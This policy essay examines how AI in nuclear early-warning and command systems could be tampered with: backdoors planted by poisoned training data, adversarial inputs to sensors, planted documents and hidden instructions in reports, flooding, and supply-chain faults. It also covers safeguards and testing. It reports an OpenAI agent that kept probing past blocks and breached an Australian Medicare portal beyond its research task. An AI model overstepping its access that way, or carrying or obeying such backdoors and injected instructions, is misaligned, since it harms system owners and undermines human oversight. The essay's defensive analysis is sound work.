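A government that lets software raise an alert without a human check has to trust that nobody has tampered with the software. Rivals could always interfere with warning systems by jamming radar, building decoys or bribing technicians, but trained models add vulnerabilities that older software did not have. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* lists poisoned training data, altered code, misleading inputs and instructions hidden in text, and warns that such tampering could spread unnoticed because large models are opaque.

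### What an attacker would want

Some attackers would want to make the warning system show a false attack. A nuclear-armed rival would seldom want this, because a country that believed the alarm might fire at the rival. A third country or a terrorist group that hoped to start a war between two other countries would have a stronger motive.

A rival planning a first strike would want to hide it or make commanders doubt a true warning. Causing doubt is probably easier because it doesn't require perfect timing on the day of the strike. If the attacker caused several false alarms over a few months, crews might distrust the system or raise its alert threshold.

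Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree protects much better against a false attack than against a hidden one. Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of fooling the satellites and an independent 30% chance of fooling the radars. The chance of faking an attack that both confirm is 9%. But the attacker can stop a real attack from being confirmed by fooling either one, and the chance of fooling at least one is 51%. In most of those cases the other sensor would still report the missiles, but officers would have contradictory evidence and only minutes to resolve it. The attacker would gain much less against a country with submarines at sea.

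An attacker can also leave the evidence alone and bury it under false reports.

### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means corrupting the data a model learns from so that it later errs. An attacker would probably try to plant a backdoor, which leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in its input. Hand-written rules do not learn from examples, so this weakness is new to warning systems.

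*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in models of every size tested, while 100 were not enough. The backdoor made the models write gibberish after a trigger. The study covered 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the poison was only 0.00016% of their training data. Researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data, which would have made the largest models the hardest to poison.

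A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish would be easy to notice and of little use to a spy. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the tested models were much smaller than the leading ones, so the result does not prove that 250 documents could plant a complex backdoor in a leading model.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous backdoor in AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) in the first stage of training, and the most effective ones read like ordinary technical writing. The researchers then trained the agents further on clean data.

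The trigger was a file path containing a certain company's name. For 92.7% of requests that included such a path, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries. If every try had the same chance, about 8% per try would produce that figure. The attack's success rate rose with size, from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the middle one. In the largest model, it was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters that an attacker would have to plant in text the agent reads.

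Ordinary tests would have missed the backdoor. At the largest size, poisoned models scored 58.5% and clean models scored 58.3% on the same general tests. Without the trigger, the poisoned models issued the command in at most 0.06% of tries.

How much of this applies to a warning centre depends on where its training data comes from. Missile classifiers are trained on the armed forces' own recordings and simulations, which nobody can add to by posting documents on the web. An attacker would need an insider or access to a contractor's computers. A rival does control one source of data, its own test launches, and could in theory use them to teach the classifier a misleading pattern. But it would then have to test its missiles differently from how it intended to use them.

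Language models are more exposed because developers train them on public text. Poisoning public data can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate of about $60 to poison 0.01% of a large collection of web images. Moving a poisoned model to an isolated network doesn't remove the backdoor. It would block the command in Hu and colleagues' experiment, which fetched a program from the attacker's website, but a backdoor that left certain warnings out of a summary would still work without a connection.

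Defenders can remove suspicious data before training, limit its influence during training, or look for signs of a backdoor afterwards, according to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). The later measures need access to the model's internals, which the buyer of a commercial model may not have. Extra training on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor. It weakened one of Souly and colleagues' backdoors, but the one in Hu and colleagues' agents survived almost intact.

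### Fooling the sensors

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. Decoys are much older and could fool hand-written rules too. AI adds a new danger because an attacker with a copy of a model can calculate which small change will mislead it, even if a person would see nothing odd.

In favourable conditions, metal reflectors placed around an object can fool software that identifies objects in radar images. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulated this attack and found that reflectors in calculated positions fooled the software 69.1% of the time on average, against 7.4% for reflectors placed at random. The rate was 99.2% if the attacker knew the angle from which the radar would look. An attacker would normally be unable to examine a military system's model, and the researchers left improving the attack on such models for future work.

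Infrared detectors have similar weaknesses. *Knowledge-Guided Adversarial Training for Infrared Object Detection via Thermal Radiation Modeling* (2026) notes that simple patches have fooled detectors of pedestrians and vehicles. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025), Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues used equipment costing under $50 to make software misread traffic signs. They also built a defence that scored up to 99% on a measure combining missed attacks and false alarms. According to *AdvDyn* (2026), which proposes a stronger attack, existing infrared attacks transfer poorly from one type of detector to another.

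None of these tests involved a missile plume, which is far hotter than a car and may be tens of thousands of kilometres from the sensor. An attacker can't stick a patch on a plume. They could change how the engine burns, but they would have to know how the classifier would respond to the change, and the missile would still have to climb and speed up. Using a missile unlike any in the classifier's training data might work better, because the attacker would not need to know anything about the model.

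The results carry over more easily to satellite images of bases and launchers, where the owner can place things around a stationary object. A country could therefore use such tricks to protect its mobile missiles from a first strike, which would give its leaders less reason to launch in a hurry.

Attackers could also feed a false signal into a satellite. *Sun sensor calibration algorithms* (2025) describes how a powerful laser could cause a false reading in the sensor a satellite uses to locate the sun. If the satellite then calculated its orientation incorrectly, it could report a real missile plume in the wrong place. This weakness doesn't depend on AI, and comparing several sensors would help to reveal the error.

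### Planted text and floods of false reports

Written reports are probably the easiest input for an outsider to manipulate because many come from public sources. An attacker could publish a false story or notice and wait for the software to collect it. Spies have long planted false reports, but language models add a weakness that human readers don't have. A model might follow an instruction hidden in a report, such as one to ignore other reports.

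The survey that cites the $60 figure also describes an attack on systems that look up documents before answering a question. Five planted documents per question misled these systems over 90% of the time. The attacker has to guess the question, but some are easy to guess in a missile alarm, such as whether the other country has announced a test.

A rival could announce a missile test as cover for a real attack. Software that matched launches to test notices would then wrongly suggest that the attack was a test, without the rival having to hack anything. The same trick might fool people. Crews could guard against it by accepting a notice only if the missile was heading for the closed area named in it, although they might have to wait for radar to be sure.

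Flooding works even if nobody believes the false reports. Suppose software picks 200 reports a day for staff to read, normally the 200 that matter. If an attacker adds 1,000 false reports that score just as highly, only about 33 of the 200 that staff read will be genuine. Writing a thousand varied reports once took many people, but a language model can do it cheaply. Flooding missile sensors would cost far more because the attacker would need real rockets or decoys.

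The staff could tighten the filter or reject whole groups of sources, but they would then also reject a true warning from those sources. Software would help if it traced reports to a common origin, but it would make the flood more effective if it counted each report as separate evidence. No public measurement shows how an intelligence staff would cope with such a flood.

### Suppliers and networks

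Warning software contains parts from many companies, and an attacker who got into one company could alter its part before delivery. This weakness existed long before AI. When a faulty chip caused the false alarms of 1980, crews recognized them as false partly because the numbers followed no sensible pattern, but an attacker could plant a fault that produces plausible numbers.

*Silent Subversion* (2026) describes a test of a similar attack in a NASA satellite simulator. A malicious component in the simulated satellite deceived the operators by sending false sensor readings in the correct format, without changing the main flight software. Comparing the satellite with others would expose the fault, unless they all contained the same component.

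Machine learning adds components that inspectors can't read. An engineer reviewing ordinary code may notice a strange line, but a trained model is a very long list of numbers.

Attackers can also interfere with messages on their way to the ground. In *SATversary* (2025), researchers attacked a machine-learning system that recognises Iridium communications satellites by the quirks of their radio signals. A jamming signal a thousand times weaker than the satellite's caused a 50% error rate. Altering the system's stored data made it accept the attacker's transmitter. But a model the researchers trained to improve forged signals could also detect them, including signals from a transmitter absent from its training data.

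### AI agents in live systems

Hackers can use AI to break into a network, and in 2026 some AI agents broke into networks without being told to. The American think tank CNAS (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta each disclosed that summer that their agents had escaped containment during cybersecurity tests. In one case, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and breached a live system at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

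The best-documented case involves Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards on the company's public models, was researching medical spending. On 19 June, after failing to get non-public data from one agency, it turned to a Medicare statistics portal and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It then read parts of the program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

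Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the portal had repeatedly blocked the agent, which kept looking for a way around the blocks, according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report.

On 10 September, 83 days after the intrusion, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal. The message went to an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. Albanese said investigators would also examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

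An agent that can do this while looking for statistics could presumably do more under a skilled hacker's direction. In *The Cyber Gap*, Ferren, Segal and Doshi argue that China has built a sophisticated hacking apparatus for use in peace and war, and that the United States lacks the defences or the deterrent to counter it. They discuss critical networks in general, so this is only indirect evidence about nuclear command.

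### When an intrusion looks like an attack

The agent in the Medicare portal listed files, read settings and tested whether it could write to the server. An enemy preparing a first strike might begin in much the same way on a nuclear command network, because a country without communications would find it harder to retaliate. Officers who found the intruder would have to judge its purpose without knowing who had sent it. Jiang (2026), a security scholar at Fudan University, writes that Chinese strategists expect such uncertainty to cause miscalculation in a crisis. Jiang adds that attacks on satellites or ground stations could compromise nuclear command.

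In *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026), Tianjiao Jiang and Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution proposed ways to reduce this danger. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes their proposals. Sisson argues that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks by the US or China on the other's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposes red lines that would stop AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own or deciding to use nuclear weapons, with added protection for energy, finance and health care. Jiang also wants a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries can't use the same term for different amounts of autonomy.

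A rule about who may start an attack would not have stopped the Medicare agent, because nobody had ordered an attack. Governments would also have to limit what agents can reach, including agents owned by private companies. Checking whether a rival was complying would be hard too. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that inspectors could tell a banned Russian missile from a permitted one by measuring neutrons, but that no comparable test exists for AI.

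The hotline deals with misreading more directly, since one government could tell the other that an intrusion was an accident, but only if it knew about the intrusion. OpenAI's first known record of the Medicare intrusion dates from almost eight weeks after it happened. If the target had been a Chinese command network, an American official who got a call on the night of the intrusion would truthfully have denied any knowledge of it, and might have seemed to be lying.

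Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that the existing military hotline works even when officials know the facts. Chinese officials refused American calls during the 2023 balloon incident, and Freeman writes that they won't talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days.

Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals. But by the American account, the two countries agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, notes that these steps include no enforcement or verification, and compares them to Cold War confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that reduce secrecy and help rivals communicate.

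### Why a secret system is hard to attack

Defenders have advantages in the core of a warning system. An agent on the internet can't reach a network that isn't connected to it. Attackers also can't rehearse against a secret system. Researchers who fool a classifier usually have access to it and can try repeatedly, but an attacker might not learn whether a trick works until they use it in an actual attack. A failed attempt could also reveal the plan.

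Adversaries may also have few trained models to attack for now, since missile warning still relies largely on hand-written rules. Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* that planners have preferred systems whose reasoning they can follow and verify. But adversaries are gaining targets as the Space Force adds machine learning to its new ground system.

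Having many sensors also makes an attack harder to fake convincingly, because an intruder would have to alter several feeds consistently. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD program that combines data from more than 300 sensors. But each feed is also a possible way in, and a false feed could go unnoticed once the data is combined.

AI can help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them, partly because defenders can search their own source code, which outsiders usually don't have. Johnson (2026), in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, reports that security experts think established security measures can largely control the risks from language models. The Medicare case partly supports this view, because a server that accepts instructions from strangers has a familiar kind of flaw. But the flaw remained, and OpenAI found the intrusion before the agency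 did. Warning centres may also be slow to make repairs, because hasty changes to their systems are risky too.

Secrecy hinders defenders too, because it keeps out the independent researchers who find many of the flaws in commercial models. An isolated network still has to take in reports, software updates and trained models, any of which can carry something harmful.

Defenders probably have the advantage over anyone trying to fake or hide a missile attack in the sensor data. The evidence is mostly indirect and rests on how much an attacker would have to know and control, because no government publishes tests of its warning system against such attacks. Attackers have the advantage in public text and in the commercial models that learn from it, where planting material is cheap and measured success rates are high. Deception is therefore more likely to reach a nuclear assessment through the intelligence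 staff's tools than through a satellite. An accidental intrusion doesn't require a skilled enemy and is most likely at a supplier, a ground station or a communications company with an internet connection.

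## What safeguards and tests can show

Intruders, faulty sensors and overly trusting crews can all corrupt the information that reaches a leader. Governments' public promises mostly cover a later step, the decision to launch. A president could keep nearly all of those promises and still order a retaliation because software had misread a satellite image. Testing can catch some of these errors, mainly those that testers can reproduce often enough to count them.

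### What governments have promised

The United States has some of the broadest wording on human control among the nuclear-armed states. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of nuclear policy, says a human will stay "in the loop" for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) records that General Cotton repeated the sentence to Congress in 2025. "Informing" could cover a warning officer's assessment, and perhaps the software behind it.

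Britain and France made nearly the same promise in a joint paper with the United States in 2022, but Lieutenant General John Shanahan notes in an article for the Arms Control Association that the paper doesn't mention AI. He adds that the State Department's draft declaration on military AI included a similar sentence, and that the final version doesn't refer to nuclear weapons. Britain does promise in its defence AI strategy to keep "human political control" of its nuclear weapons, whatever use it makes of AI.

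China has agreed to less. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", which does not cover warning or intelligence.

American law has a similar gap. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 declares that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It lists the reliability of the weapons, the authentication of commanders' messages, and the requirement that people act to carry out a president's decision. A classifier could raise a false alarm without compromising any of these.

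In its 2025 resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, the UN General Assembly demands human control and oversight of entire nuclear command systems, including the parts that use AI. It also warns that AI could distort the setting in which leaders make decisions and shorten the time they have to make them. The Assembly adopted the resolution (80/23) by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

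No nuclear-armed state voted for the resolution. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani (2026) report in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* that the three Western powers objected because the text left out AI's possible benefits for nuclear command, and that China's reasoning was similar. Russia wanted the nuclear-armed states to discuss the subject among themselves first. The resolution isn't binding, and it quotes the promise that France and Britain had already made, so those two countries probably objected to the wider demand.

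The US government also objects to global rules on AI in general. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the American delegation opposed a companion resolution as a step towards "centralized control over a critical technology".

Presidents Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next day that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (quoted in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would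 work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). Under Bessent's version, a warning centre could leave the whole assessment of an alarm to software, because assessing an alarm isn't launching an operation.

On 4 December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons included early warning systems in their call for human control. All nine nuclear-armed states had boycotted the conference, according to The Straits Times' *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

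### What "human control" leaves open

Lin describes a warning system that processes satellite and radar data without human involvement and sends the national leader a high-confidence recommendation. A human is still in the loop because the leader makes the decision, but the leader has only the information the system supplies, and automation bias makes people reluctant to doubt the system. Lin also finds it unclear whether official promises to keep a human in the loop cover the assessment of early-warning data.

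Governments could truthfully say that a person is in control under both strict and loose arrangements. One country might require an officer to study the raw tracks, telephone the radar sites and write an assessment before seeing the software's answer. Another might show the officer a score and allow thirty seconds to object before the system passes it up the chain of command.

Officials have not settled which arrangement they mean. Thirty people from government, universities and think tanks met in February 2025 to discuss the question, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) reports that they knew of no agreed meaning of human control and no American guidance or metrics for judging a proposed use of AI. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control", which also lack a fixed definition but at least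 direct attention to what the person is supposed to do.

Shanahan suggests a more concrete rule, under which officials would have to disclose any use of generative AI in an assessment that supports nuclear options. This would cover the tools that intelligence staff use, which a promise about launch decisions does not. But officials would have to attach the disclosure to individual statements, or it would be lost when an analyst copied a machine-written sentence into another report.

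Other countries could hardly check any of this. Satellites can detect silo construction and missile tests, but inspectors can't tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code it runs. Lin expects that a determined government could easily disguise that code. It could also install different software after the inspectors left. Even inspectors who read every line would not learn how often officers overrule the program. Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command can't be verified and that countries shouldn't rely on them.

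Perry World House (2026), a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the obstacles to an agreement are real but often overstated. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could stay relevant for years. Governments can refer to companies' testing practices in an agreement without exposing secret programmes, because those practices are partly public. A shared testing standard would give each government that adopted it a reason to test its own system, though it wouldn't prove that a rival was complying.

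Checks inside a country avoid this problem. Congress's audit office examined NORAD's warning computers in 1981, and a legislature could order auditors to examine a trained model in the same way. Lin expects governments to manage the risks of their own software better through self-restraint than through treaties.

### Lin's criteria in three cases

Lin offers six criteria for judging the risk of using AI in a nuclear setting. A use is safer if mistakes do little harm, if people have time to review the output, if they can check it against a clear correct answer, and if the rest of the system keeps working when the AI fails. It is also safer if companies already do something similar and if an independent safeguard can limit the worst outcome. Lin warns against combining the criteria into one score, because they measure different things, but thinks a use makes more sense the more of them it meets.

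Lin gives predictive maintenance as an example of a safer use and recommending courses of action as a riskier one. The table applies the criteria to both and to filtering missile tracks.

| Criterion | Predictive maintenance | Filtering sensor tracks | Advice to a leader in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes cost little | Usually | Only if crews still see the rejected tracks | No |
| Time to review | Days or weeks | Seconds or minutes | Minutes |
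| Clear truth to compare with | Mostly | For ordinary launches, not for an attack | No |
| System works without it | Yes | If crews keep the raw data and their skills | Partly |
| Similar commercial use | Yes | Partly, in satellite imaging | None close |
| Way to limit the worst outcome | Spare parts and backup equipment | A second kind of sensor | None after a launch |

Predictive maintenance means estimating when a part will fail so that technicians can replace it first. A wrong estimate usually wastes a part, and if the software breaks, technicians can return to a fixed schedule. Once technicians replace a part, they can't learn when it would have failed, but they can examine it to find out whether the warning was sound.

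Maintenance can also prevent false alarms. If software had traced the six-second error of 28 May 1980 to hardware, engineers might have found the faulty chip before it set off the June alarms.

The risk of a track filter depends on how crews and commanders use it. In Hays's table of risk levels, monitoring early-warning sensors is low risk, software that changes what leaders see by sorting their information is medium risk, and automated threat assessment by an opaque model is high risk. A filter could move from low to high risk without a code change if crews stopped looking at the tracks it marked as doubtful and commanders began to treat its score as the assessment.

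AI advice to a leader during an alarm does badly on every criterion. Lin considers judgements of intent inherently risky for AI because there is no clear truth to score them against. Staff could switch the program off, but the leader would still remember its recommendation. The same program does better when used for planning months ahead.

These criteria measure only risk, so a tool could score badly and still be worth having because it prevents more mistakes than it causes. It could also score well without reducing false alarms. Finding out whether a tool helps requires measuring how often each system errs.

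### How many clean trials a small error rate takes

Suppose a program makes no errors in n trials. If its true error rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. A program with an error rate above 3/n would therefore make at least one error in at least 95% of such tests, so statisticians use 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the rate.

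A thousand error-free trials show that the error rate is probably below 0.3%. Testers need about three million error-free trials to show that it is probably below one in a million. If one error occurs during the test, they need about 4.7 million trials in total.

Harmless events can supply many test cases. If sensors recorded 10,000 a year, as in the earlier invented example, fifty years would supply half a million, and a program that misread none of them would have a false-alarm rate below about 6 in a million. Real launches are scarcer. With 300 a year, a program that caught every one for ten years might still miss one in a thousand. No recordings exist of a large nuclear attack, so the rule can't limit the chance of missing one.

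The trials also have to resemble real use and be independent. Two hundred images of one rocket are closer to one trial than to two hundred. Developers could run three million simulated attacks in a few days, but they would all share the simulator's mistakes. The rule also assumes that nobody chooses the inputs, but an enemy would look for the one input in a million that makes the system fail. A retrained model is, strictly, a new program, so its count of trials starts again.

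If the satellite software and the radar software each pass 3,000 trials without an error, each probably errs less than once in a thousand trials. If their errors are also unrelated, both should err together less than about once in a million trials. But showing that the errors are unrelated by counting joint errors would take three million trials, as many as testing the joint error rate directly.

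By the same arithmetic, a warning centre would need about 300 years without a serious false alarm to show that its system raises fewer than one a century. The United States has had radars for detecting missile attacks since 1961 and has never launched by mistake. On that basis, those 65 years show at most that the yearly chance of a mistaken launch was below about 5%.

Engineers can work out what a hand-written rule will do with an input that has never occurred, so trials matter less for a rule than for a classifier. Replacing a rule with a classifier can therefore improve accuracy but leave the warning centre less sure how the system would behave in an attack.

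### Replays, simulated attacks and parallel running

Testers could start by feeding a program recorded data from a past false alarm and checking whether it recognises the alarm as false. The program would need the same information the crew had at the time, including any faulty display readings, or the test would be easier than the crew's task. However, there are few famous incidents, and developers already know the alarms were false, so a model could pass because its training data included those incidents.

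Routine events would allow a larger test. If a warning centre kept recordings of 3,703 recent cases, the number of routine calls in 1979 and early 1980, a program that called none of them an attack would have an error rate below about 0.08% for such events. A program that always answered "no attack" would also pass, so testers have to include attacks, which must be simulated.

Simulated attacks are more useful for finding where a program fails than for adding to the count of successes. Testers can insert artificial plumes into real recordings, which keeps the real background clutter, and then make the plumes dimmer, faster or more numerous until the program starts to miss them. If it fails when a plume is 20% dimmer than expected, for example, commanders have a better idea of how far they can trust it against a new missile. A team that had no part in training the program should build the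 simulation, preferably from intelligence estimates that weren't used in training. The team should also run it on separate computers, because test data on a live display caused the 1979 false alarm.

Parallel running means giving the program live data and recording its answers while crews work as before, without using its output. This tests the program on the events it would face in use, and its mistakes do no harm. At 10,000 harmless events a year, three years without a false alarm would show a false-alarm rate below one in 10,000. Testers could also check whether the satellite and radar programs err on the same events, and investigate each disagreement between the program and the crew. The results would show whether the program is better than the present system, which matters more for a warning centre than whether it is perfect.

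Running an AI program in parallel with the existing system, with its answers hidden from the crew, tests only the software. It doesn't show whether officers would defer to a wrong answer, so crews also need to use the program in exercises that include planted errors. A three-year trial also outlasts many versions of a modern AI model, and commanders would feel pressure to adopt a newer version with better scores but no live record. They could keep the tested version in service while the new one runs beside it, but their software might then be older than their rivals'.

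### Proposals for independent testing

The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* would make some of this a formal requirement. Under the proposal, five American defence and nuclear offices, including STRATCOM and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, would write a common method for assessing AI in nuclear systems, and STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it.

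With this method, testers could measure how often a model invents information, using realistic and possibly secret data. They could also test operators in conditions close to real use, including fatigue, distraction and pressure, and stage attacks on the system to see how the software and its users respond. These tests would fill the gap that parallel running leaves. However, the proposal sets no maximum error rate, so an office that wanted the software could call almost any result acceptable.

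The same proposal would add DARPA and the AI office to the Nuclear Weapons Council, the group of senior defence and energy officials that endorses military requirements for nuclear weapons. Its present members know nuclear policy and weapons production well, but none works mainly on AI. AI specialists on the council could object while engineers are still designing a system, but they might not be AI's toughest critics because they would come from organisations that develop and promote it.

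Hays's report, also for the Federation, puts more emphasis on outside review. It recommends independent audits with staged attacks and continuous checks, and identifies companies' trade secrets and excessive secrecy as the main obstacles. Auditors with security clearances who didn't build or buy the software could overcome both obstacles if contracts gave them access to the model and its training data.

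The Federation's workshop report recommends comparing each proposed use of AI with simpler technology, reorganisation or a change of doctrine, to see whether any of these would do the job with less risk. This comparison should come before any of these tests. If the aim is to give a president more time, for example, planners should compare faster software with a policy of not launching silo missiles quickly. According to the report, there is a chance to make such comparisons now because much of the American system is too old to run modern AI.

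### Hayes on reliability figures

STRATCOM already measures the reliability of its nuclear forces, and its methods show how testing can mislead the people it is meant to inform. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2020 STRATCOM instruction that the Nautilus Institute, the research organisation Hayes directs, obtained under freedom-of-information law. (He is not the Hays who wrote about modernisation.) The instruction covers the path from the launch order to the target, but not whether the warning behind the order was correct.

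Crews' ability to receive and carry out an order has its own reliability figure, but planners leave it out when they calculate whether a weapon will reach its target. In Hayes's example, a missile works 90% of the time and its crew receives and acts on a valid order 85% of the time. Their combined reliability is 76.5%, but planners who looked only at the missile would use 90%.

The instruction also grades radio links to the missile silos by colour, with 99% connectivity as green and anything below 96% as red. Hayes doubts that such grades are much of a guide to how the links would perform in war, when explosions would disrupt the atmosphere and destroy ground stations. He draws on a 1987 analysis by Ashton Carter, who argued that these conditions involve too many uncertainties for any single probability to be meaningful. The system that would operate in a nuclear war can't be tested in peacetime,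 and Hayes fears that precise peacetime figures create an "illusion of control" that could make a president more inclined to use the weapons.

He gives no measurement of that last effect, and one would be hard to obtain. The instruction is also six years old, and STRATCOM may have revised it. But his point about what the figures leave out is sound. General John Hyten, then STRATCOM's commander, told Congress in 2019 that he had not once lost contact with the nuclear forces in 27 months, and that he couldn't really explain why the system worked so well. By the 3/n rule, 27 months without a loss of contact show only that the chance of one was below roughly 11% a month, and no attack occurred during that time.

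A contractor can easily report that its AI software was available 99.9% of the time or removed 80% of false tracks, and an official could take either number as evidence that warnings are accurate. Hayes wants STRATCOM to measure the software's false positives and false negatives, its performance against deceptive inputs, and how long people take to work with it. He also notes that STRATCOM blacked out many of the test sizes and confidence levels when it released the instruction. Without the number of trials, outsiders can't tell whether a record with no errors comes from thirty tests or three million.
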